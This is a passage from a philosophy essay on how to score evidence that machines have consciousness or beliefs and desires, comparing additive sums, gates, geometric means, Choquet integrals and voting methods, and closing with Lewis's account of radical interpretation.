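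*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model that represents one kind of dependence explicitly. The model sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that is decisive according to each theory. The five levels are behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintenance of an organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. For each level, the model includes the hypothesis that a system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at that level.

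These hypotheses form a chain, so evidence for one affects the others. For example, signs that a system monitors its own processing are direct evidence for the computational hypothesis. They are weaker evidence for the organismic one because, although self-regulating organisms often have this kind of processing, many computers have it too. Because of the chain, computational signs have different weights for different theories in the model.

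One can also assume too much dependence. In a strict version of the model, having the right organisation at a deeper level guarantees having it at the levels above. Chandaria and colleagues give the counterexample of a fully conscious patient so completely paralysed that she can't even move her eyes. She has the right computational organisation but shows none of the right behaviour. They therefore prefer a version in which the right organisation at the deeper level only makes it more likely at the higher one.

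Within a level, Chandaria and colleagues still treat the indicators as independent, and they link each one directly to its level without a subfeature in between. They also reuse the support and demandingness ratings from the Digital Consciousness Model but convert them into more extreme probabilities, so each indicator carries more weight and the model is more vulnerable to double counting within a level. They present their assessments only as illustrations. The results for current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, which they say shows sensitivity to the assumptions rather than an established range.

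They also point out that a likelihood ratio applies only to a particular population. An indicator that distinguishes conscious from unconscious animals may not do so among machines. If we can't measure an indicator in a kind of system, its ratio should be 1, so that we don't treat the lack of a result as evidence that consciousness is absent. If we can measure it but another explanation accounts for a positive result, as with human-like behaviour in a language model, the result is weaker evidence.

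Correlations depend on the population in the same way. A person's report that she is in pain may draw partly on her own injury, while her ability to describe pain in others may draw partly on what she has seen or heard. In a language model, both may come from the same training text. Indicators that provided two pieces of evidence about a person could then provide little more than one about the model.

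### Discounting evidence that overlaps

Hughes and Nguyen propose the Triangulated Consciousness Assessment Stack, a framework that combines four streams of evidence: tests of behaviour, information about internal mechanisms, tests that disturb the system and observe the effect, and checks on how much human raters are responding to style. The framework explicitly discounts overlapping evidence by reducing the total weight of streams that draw on a shared channel, such as the system's text output.

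Hughes and Nguyen have reported one run, on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, using only the behavioural tests and the disturbances. The behavioural tests covered three topics, including whether the model could repair a contradiction, with five differently worded prompts for each. Each topic's score was the average over the five wordings minus a penalty for variation between them. The overall score was 0.803 out of 1, and it hardly changed when the prompt told the model to play a fully conscious being.

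The penalty rewards consistency, but consistent answers don't necessarily add evidence. A model that has learned one way of talking about itself may give much the same answer to all five wordings. Averaging the answers is safer than multiplying five likelihood ratios, because repeating an answer can't push the average beyond that answer's value.

The disturbance tests gave very different results. The model failed all four, and in three of them the results counted as a reversal of what the framework predicted for a stable signal. For example, its descriptions of itself changed too much when the prompt encouraged it to claim more or less. The results would hardly have differed so much if the disturbance tests had merely repeated the tests of behaviour. A second stream of evidence is most valuable when it could fail for reasons that would not affect the first.

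GPT-5.2 Pro graded its own behavioural answers, so some dependence remained in the scoring. The model may rate highly the kinds of answers it tends to produce. Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge this and recommend independent human raters and judges from other model families. Because the checks on human raters had not taken place, the framework's rules required them to withhold any overall credence in consciousness. The run therefore shows how the framework reports incomplete evidence, but doesn't test how well its overlap discount works.

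### One action as evidence for two roles

These models all concern consciousness, but someone could use the same kind of structure to score evidence for the folk roles. The hypotheses would be that a system has a state in the role of belief and that it has a state in the role of desire, and the indicators would be the system's actions. But a linking platitude such as P4 connects an action to both roles, so an action can't belong to just one hypothesis the way an indicator belongs to one subfeature.

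Suppose we have no idea whether a newly found machine has beliefs or desires, and give each a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. If it has both, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will go to the charging point when its battery is low. If it lacks one or both, the chance is 10 per cent, since a simple reflex might take it there. We then see it go to the charging point when its battery is low.

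The probability that it has beliefs rises to 0.82, and so does the probability that it has desires. The probability that it has both rises from 0.25 to 0.73. If belief and desire were still independent, the probability of both would be only 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. Seeing the action has made them depend on each other in our estimate, although they were independent before.

Suppose an engineer then finds that nothing in the machine plays the role of desire. The probability that it has beliefs falls from 0.82 back to 0.5. Without a desire, only a reflex could have taken the machine to the charging point, and on these figures the reflex is equally likely whether or not the machine has beliefs. The action was evidence of belief only if the machine might also have a desire. A score sheet that recorded 0.82 for belief and 0.82 for desire would omit the dependence between them, and someone who later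 corrected the entry for desire would see no reason to change the one for belief.

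## Sums, gates and interaction weights

An examiner who has scored a machine's perception, belief and desire separately needs a rule for combining the scores if she wants an overall result. Counting platitudes gives the recorder and the homing device 3 out of 6 each. Other rules average the role scores, take the lowest, multiply them, or give each combination of roles its own weight. Some of these rules rank the recorder higher and others the homing device, so she also needs a reason for choosing one.

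### Five conditions on a combining rule

The problems with counting platitudes suggest five conditions that we might ask a rule to meet, if we read the score constitutively:

1. Restatement: replacing the list with an equivalent one changes no system's score.
2. Entailment: adding a platitude that the list already entails changes no system's score.
3. Partners: when a role is empty, a system gets less credit for what it satisfies about the roles that depend on it.
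4. Small errors: failing one platitude on a long list costs little.
5. Monotonicity: satisfying another platitude never lowers the score.

A scorer who drops the platitudes about unfilled roles violates monotonicity, which is why erasing the homing device's map raised its score.

A rule that meets the restatement condition also meets the entailment condition, because adding an entailed item produces an equivalent list. But the restatement condition conflicts with the small-errors condition. Suppose a woman satisfies every platitude except P6, and a stone satisfies none. We can keep P6 and replace each of the other five with a longer sentence. P1, for example, becomes "either P1 holds and P6 is not the only platitude that fails, or all six fail". The new list is equivalent to the old one, because its items are all true exactly when P1 to P6 are all true. But the woman fails every item on the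 new list, and the stone fails only P6. If a rule depends only on which items a system satisfies, and gives the same results for equivalent lists, it must give the woman and the stone the same score.

This is the extreme case of Miller's argument about vocabulary. The same construction works for a list of any length and for any two systems that each fail at least one item, so a rule of this kind can only separate systems that pass every item from those that don't. We can refuse to count such sentences as platitudes, since they don't describe one state causing another. But milder restatements, such as splitting P2 into a separate item for each sense, can still change a graded score. The examiner therefore has to settle the list before she applies a graded rule. At the same stage, she can meet the entailment condition by removing every item that the others entail.

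The condition about partners rules out every additive score, because each item in such a score contributes the same amount whatever else the system satisfies. The condition may also conflict with the one about small errors, depending on how sharply the credit falls when a role becomes empty.

### Averaging over roles

One alternative to a plain count is to score each role by the share of platitudes mentioning it that hold, and then average the scores. The recorder satisfies both platitudes that mention perception, two of the three that mention belief, and none of the three that mention desire, so its scores are 1, 2/3 and 0, which average 5/9. The homing device's scores are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which average 1/2.

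The recorder has moved ahead only because of how the average distributes weight. The average counts each linking platitude twice, P2 under perception and belief, and P4 under belief and desire. It also gives perception as much weight as the other roles, although only two platitudes mention perception. Measured in eighteenths, P1 adds 3 to the final score, P2 adds 5, P4 adds 4 and each of the others adds 2. So the role average is still an additive score, in which P2 counts two and a half times as much as P3, although nobody chose that weighting.

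We could give each linking platitude half weight in each of its two roles. This removes the double counting, but the recorder still leads by 0.58 to 0.51, because the third of the total that goes to perception is divided among fewer platitudes.

People who rank countries have the same problems. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine many statistics into a single score for something like innovation or sustainable development. It warns that weighting all indicators equally gives more weight to dimensions with more indicators. It also describes how collinear indicators, where one is an exact linear function of the other, lead to double counting. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the single dimension they both measure has weight w₁ + w₂. In a plain count of the six platitudes, P4 and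 P6 each have a weight of 1/6, so among devices in which one goal register always produces both, that register has a weight of 1/3.

The usual remedy is to calculate the correlations between indicators, then either keep only those with low correlations or give less weight to highly correlated ones. The handbook advises caution for two reasons. Different measures of the same thing almost always correlate to some extent, so someone has to decide how high a correlation must be to suggest double counting. And a high correlation doesn't prove that two indicators measure the same thing. In an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but these could be two aspects of adopting new technology, each deserving its full weight. The handbook concludes that we have to examine what the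 indicators mean as well as their statistics.

A purely statistical method can also make the opposite error and give a platitude too little weight. Principal components analysis, which looks for the combinations of indicators that account for most of the variation, gives little weight to an indicator that doesn't correlate with the others. Suppose most machines that want things get their goals from an operator, so that P5, about needs, holds or fails independently of the other platitudes. The method would nearly remove P5 from the score. On the constitutive reading that would be a mistake, because P5 describes part of the role of desire.

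### What an additive score assumes

The OECD handbook also says that an additive score is appropriate only if the rate at which we would trade one indicator against another does not depend on the values of the remaining indicators. Air pollution, for example, does not meet this condition, because acidifying substances do much more harm to plants in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

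Grabisch (2017), in *Multicriteria decision making with interacting criteria*, gives an example with students' marks. Among students with 40 in mathematics, an examiner might prefer someone with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to someone with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Among students with 80 in mathematics, she might have the opposite preference, because she wants some ability outside science. No additive score can represent both preferences, because the mathematics mark adds the same amount to both students in each pair and so can't affect which of them comes first.

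Judgements about minds may depend on one another in this way. Someone might think the ability to draw inferences matters a great deal in a system that wants things and can use its conclusions, but much less in one that wants nothing. In the role average, P3 adds 1/9 in both cases.

Additive scores also let a system make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) objects to this in tests of general ability in AI. In its legal example, a high score for quantitative work does not make up for a citation that leads nowhere. It adds that putting two scores on a zero-to-one scale doesn't show that an increase of 0.05 is an equal improvement in both. The average over roles likewise assumes that half of perception is worth as much as half of desire.

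### Gates

A gate is a rule that lets a low score for one role limit the credit for the others. The strictest gate gives a system no credit unless it satisfies every platitude. Under it, the recorder and the homing device both score 0, and so does almost everyone else. If an examiner has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a person on each platitude, independently of the others, someone who satisfies all six will get full marks about 74 per cent of the time. With thirty platitudes, the figure is 21 per cent.

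A milder gate takes the lowest of the three role scores. The recorder gets 0 because of desire, and the homing device gets 1/3 because of belief. Another possibility is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The recorder again gets 0, and the homing device gets

(1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3)^(1/3) = (1/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.48

The OECD handbook recommends the geometric mean as a compromise between full compensation and none. In its example, two countries score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the uneven country's low scores by one point would increase its geometric mean by 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the balanced country, so improving a low score has a larger effect.

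This sensitivity to low scores becomes extreme near zero. Suppose an engineer gives the recorder a state that points its camera at whatever that state specifies. The recorder then satisfies P6, so its score for desire rises from 0 to 1/3 and its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.61. A longer list doesn't solve the problem. If twenty platitudes mention desire and the other roles score close to 1, satisfying one of them can raise the geometric mean from 0 to more than 0.3. The minimum rises by only 0.05, so on a long list it satisfies both the condition about partners and the one about small errors.

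A different drawback of the minimum is that it ignores every role except the weakest, so the recorder's score stays at 0 however much its perception and inference improve. The condition about partners doesn't require this. No platitude in the small theory links perception directly to desire, so an empty desire role is a reason to reduce the credit for belief, but at most an indirect reason to reduce the credit for perception.

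### Gates and counts for AI systems

The choice between sums and gates also arises in assessments of AI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a simple average across mental abilities can overstate a system's general competence when a basic ability is weak. It notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory or processing speed can restrict reasoning and learning. The first finding is a correlation in humans and does not show that one ability depends on another. The evidence about working memory is a better reason for a gate, because it concerns what happens to reasoning when something it relies on is weak.

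In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) proposes both a gate and a count for deciding what we owe to AI systems that might be conscious. She assesses five dimensions: experience, good or bad feeling, awareness of one's own processing, a continuing sense of self, and agency. The evidence on each can cross up to three thresholds. Under the gate, a system reaches Stage 2 only if the evidence for both experience and awareness of its own processing has crossed the lowest threshold, and Stage 3 also requires agency and a continuing sense of self. Under the count, a system reaches Stage 2 if the evidence crosses the lowest threshold on any three dimensions or the middle threshold on any one.

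One of Mikeda's cases is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer, carries out tasks and remembers earlier sessions. It is strong on agency, but she finds only weak evidence of experience, so under the gate it can't rise above Stage 1. She also puts it at Stage 1 under the count, saying that two or three dimensions have crossed the lowest threshold. Yet she finds that self-awareness and a sense of self have crossed it, and that agency is approaching the middle threshold. If that means agency has crossed the lowest one too, the total is three, which is Stage 2 by her rule. The two methods then give different stages, entirely because they differ on whether agency can count without experience.

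Mikeda recognises that the gate relies on a contested theory of consciousness and that the count may miss real dependencies. She suggests using both, and treats passing both as the strongest evidence. But both methods use the same five assessments, so they are not independent tests.

A gate can also be partly open. In Chandaria and colleagues' worked examples, a level has a 0.8 probability of having the right organisation if the next level down has it, and 0.2 if it does not. A missing level counts against the one above it without ruling it out. This effect weakens with distance. Before other evidence is considered, whether a level has the right organisation changes the probability by 0.6 for the level directly above it, 0.36 two levels up and about 0.13 four levels up. These are probabilities, so they suit an evidential reading. A rule for the constitutive reading would have to reduce credit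 in a similar way.

### The Choquet integral, step by step

The Choquet integral gives weights to groups of items as well as to single items. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) introduces it with preferences that an ordinary weighted sum cannot represent. Option A scores 0.4 on each of two criteria, option B scores 0 and 1, and option C scores 1 and 0. Someone likes B and C equally but prefers A because it is balanced. For a weighted sum to rate B and C equally, each criterion must have a weight of 0.5. B and C then get 0.5 and A gets only 0.4, so the sum wrongly ranks A below them.

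The solution is to give each criterion a weight of 0.3 on its own, and the two together a weight of 1. Option A scores 0.4 on both criteria, so its total is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Options B and C each score 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so each totals 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. For an option with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the joint weight of 1 applies to the 0.2 that both criteria reach, and the single weight of 0.3 applies to the remaining 0.6 on the higher-scoring criterion. The total is (0.2 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.38.

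With three roles there are three steps. Arrange a system's role scores from lowest to highest and call them s₁, s₂ and s₃. All three roles reach s₁, only two continue to s₂, and only one continues to s₃. So the score is

s₁ × (weight of all three roles) + (s₂ − s₁) × (weight of the two higher roles) + (s₃ − s₂) × (weight of the highest role)

Suppose any single role has a weight of 0.1, any two have 0.4, and all three have 1. Then:

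Recorder: 0 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.30

Homing device: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.42

The weight of two roles together is twice the sum of their separate weights, so a role adds more when combined with another, which satisfies the condition about partners. The ability to draw inferences, P3, adds 0.10 to the recorder's score but 0.20 to the score of someone who already satisfies the other five platitudes.

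Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, writes the same rule as a weighted sum of the separate scores plus a correction for each group, which is a weight times the lowest score in the group. With the weights above, this gives 0.1 times the sum of the three role scores, plus 0.2 times the sum of the lower score in each of the three pairs, plus 0.1 times the lowest score of all. The recorder gets 0.17 from its separate roles, 0.13 from the pair of perception and belief, and nothing from any group that includes desire.

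We can turn the Choquet integral into several of the other rules by choosing the weights. If the weight of every group is the sum of its members' weights, there are no corrections and the result is a weighted average. If every group except the complete one has a weight of 0, the result is the minimum score. We can also make one item a veto by giving a weight of 0 to every group that leaves it out. The total then cannot exceed that item's score.

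### Weights for overlapping items

The same device can reduce the credit for items that overlap. Grabisch, in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, considers a school that values science somewhat more than literature and weights mathematics, physics and literature in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. Student A has marks of 18, 16 and 10, and student C has 14, 15 and 15. The weighted sum is 15.25 for A and 14.62 for C, although the school would prefer C, who has no weak subject. Grabisch explains that good mathematicians are usually good at physics too, so the sum counts A's strength in science twice.

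He therefore gives mathematics and physics 0.45 each but only 0.5 together. Literature has 0.3 on its own and 0.9 with either science. Student A's lowest mark is 10, which all three subjects reach. The two sciences continue together for another 6 points, and mathematics continues alone for another 2, so the total is

10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.45 = 13.9

Student C scores 14.9 and comes first. The same set of weights represents both the overlap between the sciences and the value of combining science with literature.

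Grabisch calls mathematics and physics "redundant", but students' marks in the two subjects are only correlated, and neither mark entails the other. Marichal distinguishes correlation, which a table of marks can show, from whether one subject can substitute for another, which is a judgement about what matters and can't be read from the table. He still recommends lowering the joint weight in both cases. On the constitutive reading of the platitudes, we should lower the joint weight of two platitudes only when their content overlaps, as when both include P2, and not merely because they are correlated. If one platitude entails another, the pair should have the same weight as the stronger one.

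Weights can also show which roles are partners. The weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 treat every pair of roles alike, but perception and desire are not partners in the small theory. Lowering that pair's weight to 0.2, the sum of the two roles' separate weights, leaves the recorder's score at 0.30 and reduces the homing device's to 0.38.

### The rules compared

The table gives the results for the recorder, the homing device and a person who fails only P6, using the original Choquet weights. The last column assumes that the examiner has settled a long list and removed the entailed items, so only the conditions about partners, small errors and monotonicity remain.

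| Rule | Recorder | Homing device | Person who fails only P6 | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | small errors |
| Plain count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | partners |
| Average over roles | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.89 | partners |
| Minimum over roles | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | none |
| Geometric mean over roles | 0 | 0.48 | 0.87 | small errors, when a role is nearly empty |
| Choquet integral | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.80 | none |

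Every graded rule scores the person much higher than either machine, but the rules differ on which machine ranks second. The minimum and the Choquet integral fail none of the remaining conditions, but both depend on further choices that the conditions don't determine.

None of the graded rules corrects for a badly divided list. If we divide P2 into five versions, one for each sense, the homing device's minimum falls from 0.33 to 0.14. The recorder's minimum stays at 0 however we divide the platitudes, because no division produces a platitude about desire that the recorder satisfies.

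### Where the weights could come from

The Choquet weights in the table are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. Let a be the weight of any one role and b the weight of any two. The recorder scores higher than the homing device whenever

a + 3b > 2

With weights of 0.1 and 0.4, the left-hand side is 1.3, and the homing device scores higher. With weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the left-hand side is 2.1, and the recorder scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.48. Both sets of weights make two roles worth more than nothing and less than all three, so we would need a good reason to prefer one set.

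Marichal interprets the weight of a group as the overall score of a case that completely satisfies everything in the group and nothing outside it. To set the weight for perception and belief, we would ask what score a system deserves if it fully plays those two roles and has no desires. But P4 is part of the role of belief, so no system can fully play that role without desires, and we would be scoring an impossible case. Grabisch and Labreuche recognise a similar difficulty in business decisions, where the cases that define the weights may not correspond to real options and people may be uncomfortable comparing them.

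We could avoid the impossible case by giving weights directly to groups of platitudes. A system either satisfies a platitude or doesn't, so its score is then the weight of the group it satisfies. The recorder satisfies P1, P2 and P3, so its score is the weight of that group. We hoped the rule would tell us what score the recorder should get, but we need to know that score before we can complete the rule.

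Weighing every group separately also requires too many weights. A list of n items has 2ⁿ − 2 groups to weigh, leaving out the empty group and the complete one. That makes 6 for three roles, 62 for six platitudes and more than a billion for thirty. Grabisch and Labreuche describe simpler versions that allow interactions only between pairs, which would need 465 coefficients for thirty platitudes. A computer can manage that many, but somebody still has to supply the judgements.

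One way to set the weights is to take cases whose overall scores we already know and have a program find the weights that reproduce those scores most closely. In folk psychology, though, we are sure only about ordinary adults, who satisfy nearly all the platitudes, and stones, which satisfy none. We can learn little from these cases about how to weight groups that contain only some of the platitudes. Grabisch recommends a procedure that starts from equal weights and keeps each coefficient close to its starting value unless the data concern it. With only adults and stones as data, the procedure would score mixed cases roughly as a plain average does, and would miss the interactions we wanted to represent.

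Weights can also come from people's opinions. The OECD handbook describes asking experts to divide a budget of 100 points among the indicators, which works for up to 10 or 12 indicators. In conjoint analysis, people compare whole imaginary cases and a statistician works out how much each feature contributed to their judgments. This suits the platitudes better, because we could describe various machines to ordinary speakers and ask which come closest to having beliefs. If the meaning of "belief" is common knowledge, as Lewis held, their answers are evidence about it. But the results of such surveys depend on who takes part and how researchers word the questions. And if speakers are unsure about the recorder, the weights will be uncertain too.

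The handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones. In its example, an index of technological achievement, Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second with weights based on experts' comparisons of pairs of indicators. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that maximise its score, which leaves several countries tied for first. If we applied this method to the platitudes without limits on the weights, it would score the recorder only on P1, P2 and P3 and the homing device only on P1, P4 and P6, and both would get full marks.

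### Comparing without a common scale

Even with agreed weights, the Choquet integral requires ordering the role scores from lowest to highest. That makes sense only if something that scores 2/3 for belief and 1/2 for perception fills the belief role more fully than the perception role. Marichal points out that if we could stretch or shift each criterion's scale separately, and a case with the same score on every criterion had to get that score overall, the only meaningful rules would be those that copy one criterion and ignore the rest. A role's score is the share of its platitudes satisfied, so it depends on which platitudes are listed. Adding the entailed item about rain lowers the homing device's score for perception from 1/2 to 1/3, although the device hasn't changed.

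We could instead ask only which system does better on each role, not by how much. The recorder does better on perception and belief, and the homing device does better on desire, so the recorder wins by two roles to one. This is Condorcet's method, which the OECD handbook recommends when a large lead in one respect should not make up for losses in others. With three or more systems, it may fail to produce a ranking. In Condorcet's example, with 60 voters or indicators, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

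Borda, another French mathematician of the period, proposed giving each candidate points for its place in each ranking. This always produces totals, but they depend on who else is in the comparison. In one of the handbook's examples, four countries finish in the order A, B, C, D, and removing D reverses the order of the other three. Our two machines can switch places too. The recorder leads when we compare them alone, but if we add two gadgets, one satisfying only P5 and the other only P6, the homing device moves ahead by 7 points to 6, because the recorder now has three systems above it for desire instead of one. The handbook presents such cases as consequences of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no way of combining rankings has every property we would want. We can also learn only which machine is closer to having beliefs from a ranking, not whether either is close.

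### What gates assume

Gates are the most natural way to give partner roles their importance, but a gate on desire assumes much of what is in dispute. With such a gate, the recorder gets no credit for taking in information and reasoning with it. That would be correct if belief without desire were incoherent, but the argument that it is incoherent is weak, because the recorder's store seems to do part of what belief does. A score of 0 from the minimum or the geometric mean therefore can't show that the recorder has no beliefs, because we get that score only by assuming something close to that.

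Using the minimum as the score also obscures differences between systems. The recorder scores 0, the same as a stone. The machine that wants things and acts but has no working senses would score 0 too, even when it meets the cluster clause.

A further objection is that these gates favour the homing device. In the table, it scores higher than the recorder on the minimum, the geometric mean and the Choquet integral. Yet its map of which movements lead where never changes, whatever its sensors register. If someone moves a wall, the device will keep driving into it. Many people would hesitate to call this a belief. A defender could answer that people also have convictions that no evidence will shift. But unlike the homing device, a person with a fixed conviction still revises many of her other beliefs.

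The homing device passes the gates only because it satisfies P4, which links belief and desire and counts towards its score for both. P4 is the only platitude mentioning belief that the device satisfies, so without it the device's score for belief would be 0, and so would its minimum. We could require a machine to satisfy, for each role, at least one platitude that mentions no other role. For belief, this means P3, which the device fails because it draws no inferences. Both machines would then score 0.

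The scores also depend on where we put the gate. Suppose we make P4 compulsory, as Lewis considered doing with certain platitudes, and otherwise count platitudes. The homing device still scores 3 out of 6, but the recorder scores 0. If we make P2 compulsory instead, the recorder still scores 3 out of 6 and the homing device scores 0. Someone who thinks beliefs must guide action will prefer a gate at P4, and someone who thinks they must respond to what we perceive will prefer one at P2. The five conditions don't favour either choice.

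## Scoring the whole assignment of roles at once

Sums and gates both start from separate scores for perception, belief and desire. Lewis's idea of near-realization suggests that we instead propose a state for every role at once, judge how well the whole proposal fits the system, and compare it with other proposals about the same system.

### The nearest realization

To apply Lewis's rule that mental terms name the members of the nearest realization, we need to compare candidate realizations and set a threshold for how near the nearest must be. We could propose that a woman's beliefs are the states that respond to what she sees and guide what she does, or that they are her moods. The first proposal is nearer because it makes many more of the platitudes true. If it also meets the threshold, "belief" refers to those states. Otherwise, "belief" refers to nothing in her.

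Lewis found nearness hard to analyse, but his detective story shows why counting false sentences would be a poor way to do it. One of the clues is a clock that is seventeen minutes fast. Suppose the detective took all thirty times in his story from that clock. He would have said thirty false things, but subtracting seventeen minutes from each time would make the story true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. If the thirty times were wrong by unrelated amounts, the story would need thirty different corrections, and we might start to doubt that he was describing these three people.

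### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) applies the same approach to the whole of a person's mind. He imagines that we know every physical fact about Karl, including how Karl would have moved in other circumstances, and must work out from these facts alone what he believes, wants and means. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, rather than to offer a practical method for discovering them. He answers that an interpretation of Karl is correct if it more or less conforms to our general theory of persons, which he again takes to be a mass of platitudes and organises into six principles.

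| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for the life he has led |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl's attitudes to speech fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings |
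| Manifestation | What Karl can be brought to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis warns that the six principles are not independent. He argues, for example, that Truthfulness, Rationalization and Triangle together make Manifestation redundant. The redundancy doesn't matter if some interpretation satisfies every principle, because dropping Manifestation wouldn't change which interpretations pass. But Lewis thinks that sometimes no interpretation will satisfy them all, and we will have to balance them against one another. An interpretation that violates Manifestation must also violate at least one of the three principles that imply it. If we balanced the principles by counting violations, we would count that one fault at least twice. So judging an interpretation as a whole doesn't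 prevent double counting if the principles overlap.

One of Lewis's examples of such a conflict is a compulsive thief with confused desires. Suppose the thief steals a scarf he has no use for and is ashamed of the theft. We can give him a reason for it by saying that he wanted the scarf more than he wanted to be honest, but that desire is hard to understand. If we say instead that he wanted above all to be honest, his desires make sense but his action doesn't. Lewis accepts that different compromises may be equally good, and that the thief's desires are then to some extent indeterminate.

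We can't avoid these conflicts by scoring each attitude alone. If Karl leaves his umbrella shut in the rain, the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together fit his behavior badly. Changing either one removes the problem, so neither has a degree of fit of its own. Even in the step-by-step method that Lewis prefers, we assign all of Karl's beliefs and desires together before working out what his sentences mean. If the meanings couldn't be worked out separately either, Lewis would fall back on the "holistic non-method", which is to try every complete interpretation and see which ones satisfy the principles best. He says this would be no great defeat, since he never wanted a practical procedure.

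### What Karl would have done

The 1974 paper presents Charity and Rationalization as separate requirements, one mainly about evidence and the other about behaviour. Elliott argues that this is misleading, because in Lewis's later work both belong to a single requirement about how a person would act on different evidence. In a simplified version, Lewis represents Karl's initial beliefs by a function C, which gives probabilities to the ways the world might be, and his basic desires by a function V, which gives them values. After Karl receives evidence e, his probabilities become C(· | e). The pair (C, V) fits Karl if, for every e he might receive,

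what Karl would do after e has at least as high an expected value, by C(· | e) and V, as anything else he could do

The words "for every e" rule out interpretations that fit what someone does but not what he would do given other evidence. Suppose Karl sets out with his umbrella shut, and holding it open would reduce his comfort by 2 units. On one interpretation, he thinks the chance of rain is 10 per cent and getting wet would reduce his comfort by 10 units. The expected loss from keeping the umbrella shut is then 1 unit, so he keeps it shut. On another, he thinks the chance is 90 per cent but doesn't mind getting wet, so his behaviour fits this interpretation too. But suppose he would open the umbrella if he felt a few drops. On the first interpretation, the drops might raise his probability of rain to 95 per cent and the expected loss from keeping the umbrella shut to 9.5 units, which explains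 why he would open it. On the second, he would still have no reason to open it.

Elliott uses this point to answer an objection about combining the principles. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, argues that finding the best interpretation would require combining several criteria, and that there is no satisfactory way to combine them. In Elliott's summary, she treats Charity, Rationalization and a preference for natural contents as three voters, each ranking all the interpretations. One criterion would not be enough because, as Hattiangadi says in a summary of a talk, each seems to produce ties between interpretations on its own.

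The difficulty resembles the problem of combining rankings of countries or machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists some conditions that no voting procedure can jointly meet, except in the simplest cases. These include respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two, and having no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

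Elliott replies that evidence and behaviour are not independent voters. A voter who looks only at Karl's actual evidence and one who looks only at his actual behaviour would both ignore what he would have done on feeling the drops. Similarly, Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run away from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never meets a clown. Elliott thinks we could instead treat fit and reasonableness as the voters, with fit taking priority and reasonableness mainly breaking ties.

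If reasonableness only broke ties, this procedure would satisfy the first two of Arrow's conditions and violate the third, because fit would be a dictator. That would be objectionable in an election, but principles of interpretation aren't entitled to equal weight. This reply works well for Karl, who fits some interpretation closely, but is less helpful for systems that fit every interpretation badly. The recorder fits well on how evidence affects belief, and the homing device on how belief and desire affect action. To say which fits better overall, we have to weigh these two parts against each other, so the problem of combining criteria arises again within fit. Elliott notes that Lewis gave no precise account of when an imperfect occupant is good enough, and that he would have thought it fruitless to look for one.

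### When several interpretations fit

Lewis ended his 1974 paper with a declaration of faith. If anyone proved that two interpretations could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints while differing in more than the grammatical details of Karl's language, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. In the 1980s he accepted that fit alone leaves the contents of beliefs and desires very badly underdetermined. Elliott defends Lewis by pointing out that Lewis never relied on fit alone.

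Suppose Karl keeps his umbrella shut even after feeling raindrops. He may not mind getting wet, or he may hate it and believe that open umbrellas let all the water through. If we show him a dry person under an umbrella and he still keeps his shut, we can keep the second interpretation by supposing that he distrusts what he sees on wet days. With strange enough assumptions about how Karl learns from evidence, an interpreter can keep both interpretations consistent with what he does.

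To fix this, Lewis adds "principles of humanity", which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life. They exclude some basic desires, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. They also exclude bizarre expectations and artificial contents, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case wanting to live for an even number of weeks. Nothing in Karl's life gives him reason to think that umbrellas let water through, so the principles favour the more ordinary interpretation.

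The principles of humanity also help with an odd consequence of the simplified formula. If V gives every possibility the same value, every action has the same expected value, so anything Karl does is as good as the alternatives, whatever he believes. The same assignment fits the recorder. It also fits a stone perfectly, much as the stone got a perfect score when vacuous truths counted. Lewis has two ways to reject this assignment. He held that folk psychology limits the basic desires people can lack as well as those they can have, so total indifference is not a reasonable interpretation of a person. He also required beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, and a stone has no such states.

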